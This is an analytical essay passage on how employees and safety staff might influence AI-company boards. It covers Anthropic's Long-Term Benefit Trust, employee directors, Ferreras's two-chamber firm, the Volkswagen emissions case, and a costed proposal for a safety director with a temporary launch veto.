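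If he is right, Anthropic's founders and staff are now more able to overrule the trust than its investors are. Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares in general elections, so they are less of a threat to the trust than its early critics thought. The founders might need employees' votes to weaken the trust, which would give staff some power to protect it. But that power is very unequal, because Class E votes mostly depend on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity. Someone who pledged $20 million of stock would have about 40 times the votes of someone who pledged $500,000, and a recently hired safety tester may have almost none.

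### Can an employee reach the trustees?

Anthropic sends its trustees the comments staff make on draft Risk Reports, so the engineer's memo about the monitor should reach them if she submits it as a comment on a draft. Between reports, she could write to Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust. But the company describes the trustees' job as selecting directors and advising the board and management, and no published rule entitles an employee to a hearing or a reply.

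The engineer could also face more legal risk by writing to Shah than by writing to her manager. As a trustee, Shah can remove some directors but can't give her orders, so a court might decide that SB 53 does not protect a report to him.

Even if the trustees fully agree with the engineer's memo, they can advise the directors to delay the launch but can't order them to. The trustees would also have to decide whether she or her executives are right about the monitor. They could judge this better if they employed a few technical staff who could repeat her tests and did not report to Anthropic's management.

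### Did the trust protect the promise to pause?

The best available test of the trust is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its 2023 promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. If Anthropic followed its rules for changing the policy, the trustees knew about the plan in advance and directors they had appointed took part in the decision.

The trust did not preserve the pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change, since a trustee could accept in good faith Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could leave the field to less careful companies. Jacob Coxon attacked that argument when he resigned in September. Or the trustees may have objected and been overruled, since the rules required the board to consult them but not to obey them. Hastings was still the lead independent director in October, so they had not used their strongest sanction against him. The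 trustees gained some new powers over Risk Reports, but the fixed pledge was more useful to an employee.

The staff's view is harder to judge. Mrinank Sharma resigned that month without explaining why. Five months later, 533 Anthropic employees signed Pacing the Frontier, which argued that no company could slow down alone. The company's reason for dropping the pledge was similar, so many signers may have supported the change, though some probably wanted to keep the pledge until governments acted.

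Outsiders criticised the change harshly. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accused the company in a statement headed "MisAnthropic" of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists signatories including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. They also include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival xAI, and some people who want AI to develop faster, so they didn't all object for the same reasons.

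Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, pointing out that the company had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and fought the Pentagon. thezvi, who discusses the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive. They are evidence that Anthropic's executives sometimes choose caution even when it costs the company money, but they don't show that the trust made them do it.

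### Do mission guardians go too far or give in?

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter worry that mission guardians may overreach. Trustees who own no shares lose nothing if they block a product that would have been safe and profitable, and investors can't vote them out. Trustees may also come to treat their own political opinions as part of the company's mission.

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as an example. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker for $326 million in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand and its social mission, but kept control of finances and operations. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies, and several American states withdrew investments from Unilever in response.

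Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling in the West Bank. The independent board sued in July 2022. A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements on Gaza. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025, Magnum introduced term limits that forced out the independent board's chair.

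An investor could reasonably complain that people chosen to look after an ice cream brand had drawn its owner into a dispute over the West Bank. But they did not get their way, because Unilever still controlled the business and could sell the disputed part. The case is better evidence that a vague mission leads to lawsuits than that guardians have too much power. Anthropic's purpose, to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, is at least as vague. A dispute over whether a monitor works would be easier to settle with evidence than one about the West Bank, though the trustees would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

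Investors in Anthropic also have less reason to say the trust surprised them. According to NDTV Profit, the company described the trust on the cover of its prospectus and warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Investors who dislike the arrangement can pay less for the shares or invest elsewhere.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, raises the opposite worry, that staff and suppliers with a stake in growth will wear the guardians down. Anthropic's bills show how this could happen without anyone threatening the trustees. The company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the deals, according to reporting that thezvi quotes. If the payments were spread evenly, six months would cost between $22.5 billion and $32 billion:

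$450 billion ÷ 10 ÷ 2 = $22.5 billion

$450 billion ÷ 7 ÷ 2 = $32.1 billion

Anthropic would owe tens of billions of dollars for chips even if it paused training. It could survive, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and would still earn money from its existing models. But a trustee who favoured a long pause would need to explain why the company should pay for chips it was not fully using.

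Critics of OpenAI's old board thought it had overreached by dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, and commercial pressure made it give way within five days. For an employee who wants a launch delayed, overseers who give in are a greater danger than overseers who overreach. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor cited by HeadTopics, thinks Anthropic's trust can hold the company to safety only up to a point.

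### What happens when employees elect directors?

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, would give employees much more power than a trust does. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she compares a company to a country with a two-chamber parliament. Shareholders would elect one chamber and employees the other, and executives would need a majority in both. She argues that workers invest their labour in a company just as shareholders invest their money, so neither group should govern the other.

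Under Ferreras's proposal, a chamber elected by an AI company's staff could reject a launch plan that the investors' chamber had approved. Such a chamber could also have stopped OpenAI's directors from dismissing Altman, a decision the staff reversed only by threatening to leave. But the proposal assumes that workers and shareholders often want different things, and AI researchers are usually both. If they expect a launch to raise the value of their shares, their chamber may vote the same way as the investors' chamber.

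No country has tried her plan on a large scale, so the best evidence comes from companies where employees elect a minority of the directors. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied German stock corporations in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). German law had reserved a third of the seats on these companies' supervisory boards for employees. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives but does not manage the company day to day. In August 1994, Germany abolished this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones.

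The date created a natural experiment, because a company with 300 employees that incorporated in July 1994 had to keep its employee directors, while a similar one that incorporated that September didn't need any. The economists compared companies formed shortly before and after the change. They also checked whether limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, had changed at the same time for some other reason.

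They found no effect on wages, on the gap between better- and worse-paid workers, or on labour's share of the company's income. Investors also did not hold back for fear that employees would take the profits. If anything, companies with employee directors invested more in buildings and equipment.

The study measured wages and investment, not product safety. It suggests that opponents exaggerate when they say employee directors would deter investment, at least at smaller companies where shareholders keep a majority of board seats. It also gives employees reason to expect less from board representation, because holding a third of the seats did not even raise their pay.

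*Voice at Work* (2021), by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, examined a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees a right to representation in companies with at least 150 workers. Under Hirschman's theory, fewer people should have quit once they could complain to the board. The economists found no drop in quitting, and at most small improvements in job security, health and wages. Their interviews and surveys indicated that the representatives mainly helped workers and managers share information and gained little power over decisions.

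That could still help our engineer. Her first problem is that directors may never hear about the monitor, and an employee director could tell them. Neither study offers direct evidence on whether they would then delay the launch. Scholz and Vitols (2019) found that German companies where employees had more influence on the board were more likely to adopt concrete environmental policies, such as targets for cutting emissions. But companies that already cared about the environment may also have treated their workers better, so the employee directors may not have caused the difference.

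### Why didn't employee directors stop Volkswagen's fraud?

Having employee directors did not prevent Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. Employee representatives held 10 of the 20 seats on its supervisory board while the company was selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads, and American regulators made the fraud public in September 2015.

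There is no good evidence that the employee directors knew about the software, which engineers and managers had hidden. Ferdinand Piëch, a former chairman, later claimed that he had warned several senior board members months before the scandal broke, but they denied it. Volkswagen's culture also discouraged people from reporting bad news. Bernd Osterloh, who led the works council and sat on the supervisory board, wrote to staff that the company needed a climate in which people could raise problems openly with their superiors. He had been on the board for a decade, so having an employee representative there had not created that climate.

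Volkswagen's employee directors did have real power over its factories. A special law requires two thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a factory, so the employees' half can block such a decision. Their voters cared most about jobs, and diesel cars provided jobs. In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015), Elson, Ferrere and Goossen argue that employee representation, together with control by a family and a state government, weakened the board's oversight. But Fiat Chrysler, which had no employee directors, also settled American accusations that it had cheated on diesel emissions. Volkswagen's experience therefore shows that employee seats are not enough to prevent such a fraud, but it is weak evidence that they help cause one.

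The comparison with AI is also limited because Volkswagen's engineers were deliberately breaking the law and had strong reasons to keep quiet, whereas our engineer wants the board to know about her monitor. An employee director would probably help her more than one would have helped a Volkswagen engineer. But a director elected by the whole staff might resist her concerns, much as Osterloh's voters would have resisted a request to stop selling diesels.

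### Would employees with shares vote for caution?

Many employees of AI companies have far more money at stake than German car workers. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. When it went public in November 2026, it was worth about $1.5 trillion:

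$1,500 billion ÷ $61.5 billion = 24.4

Suppose an employee kept $1 million of shares in 2025. Anthropic has since issued many new shares, so its share price has risen less than the company's total value. Even if we halve the gain to allow for this, her shares are worth about $12 million. A delay that lowers the share price by 2 percent would cost her $240,000.

That is a good reason to vote against a delay, but perhaps not a decisive one. Someone with $12 million can afford to lose $240,000 more easily than most people, and she may think that an unsafe launch would damage the company much more than a delay would. She may also have pledged most of her shares to charity. If she pledged 80 percent, as Anthropic's founders have done with their wealth, she would personally lose only $48,000. The other $192,000 would come out of her donations, which she might mind just as much if she thinks they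 will save lives.

Research on ordinary companies weakly suggests that employee influence makes a company more cautious. In *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck found that American companies where employees controlled a substantial block of votes took fewer risks and grew more slowly than others, probably because those workers wanted to protect their wages and jobs. AI researchers can find another job within weeks and have much of their wealth in shares, so they have less to fear from taking risks and more to gain.

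The 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July statement are the best evidence about AI staff in particular. If all 5,300 employees could vote, a majority would be 2,651, and the signatories would supply only a fifth of it:

533 ÷ 2,651 = 20.1%

Some people who didn't sign would surely vote for a delay if they saw the engineer's results. But some who did sign would vote against it, because they wanted every company to slow down together. A company-wide vote on a single launch could easily go against her.

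### A seat or a veto for safety staff

A board seat reserved for safety staff would avoid this problem. Suppose 300 of the 5,300 employees test models, build monitors or work on security. They would cast only 5.7 percent of the votes in an election for a general employee director, but all of the votes in an election for a safety director. The safety director would probably understand the monitor's failure at once and could ask the chief executive about it in front of the other directors.

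A director elected by safety staff would still need three other votes on a board of seven. Under Delaware law, she would also owe her duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to the staff who elected her, and she could rarely tell them what the board had discussed. Executives might try to influence the election by deciding who counts as safety staff. If they moved the team most critical of them into the product division, its members would lose their votes.

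A veto would be stronger, and the drug industry has something like it. In the European Union, a company can't release a batch of medicine until a "qualified person", often an employee, has certified that it was made and checked according to the rules. Regulators can suspend qualified persons who neglect the job, which gives them a personal reason to resist a manager who wants a batch shipped. But they compare each batch with an agreed standard, and AI companies have no such standard for how many break-ins a monitor may miss. A safety employee with a veto would therefore rely much more on her own judgement.

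A temporary veto would limit the damage from poor judgement. Say the safety director can delay any launch by two weeks, after which the rest of the board can overrule her. The company launches 20 products a year, and one has a serious flaw. She spots that flaw 80 percent of the time and wrongly delays 10 percent of the other 19 launches. On average she causes 2.7 delays a year:

0.8 + (0.1 × 19) = 2.7

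If each delay costs $50 million, the veto costs $135 million a year. It pays for itself if a flawed launch would do more than about $169 million of harm on average:

$135 million ÷ 0.8 = $168.75 million

If one flawed launch in five led to a billion-dollar disaster, the average loss per flawed launch would be $200 million, and the company should accept the veto. At one in ten, the average would be $100 million, and the veto would cost more than it saved. These numbers are invented, and the second calculation assumes that each useful delay leads to a repair. People may disagree about the veto because they disagree about how often a weak safeguard ends in disaster.

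| Arrangement | Who chooses the person | What our engineer gains before a launch in eight days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Advice to the board, if the trustees hear in time | No known direct channel for staff |
| General employee director | All employees | Someone who can tell the board about the monitor | Most voters may want the launch |
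| Ferreras's employee chamber | All employees | A possible refusal to approve the launch | Its members may also be shareholders |
| Safety director | Safety staff | An informed advocate on the board | One vote out of seven |
| Safety director with a temporary veto | Safety staff | Two weeks to repair the monitor | Needless delays, and pressure on the person who orders them |

The person with the veto would need protection against being dismissed for using it. If she had unvested equity, executives could cost her a lot of money by dismissing her, so the company might let her equity keep vesting for a fixed term and require the trust's consent before anyone could remove her.

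Anthropic could give its safety staff a say in choosing directors without giving employees any new votes. The trustees already choose directors, so they could ask the safety staff to nominate candidates when a seat they fill next becomes free. If the charter or stock exchange rules made it awkward to appoint a current employee, the trustees could choose someone who had recently left. Christiano's appointment at OpenAI shows that a former safety researcher can join the board that controls an AI company, although OpenAI's safety staff did not elect him.
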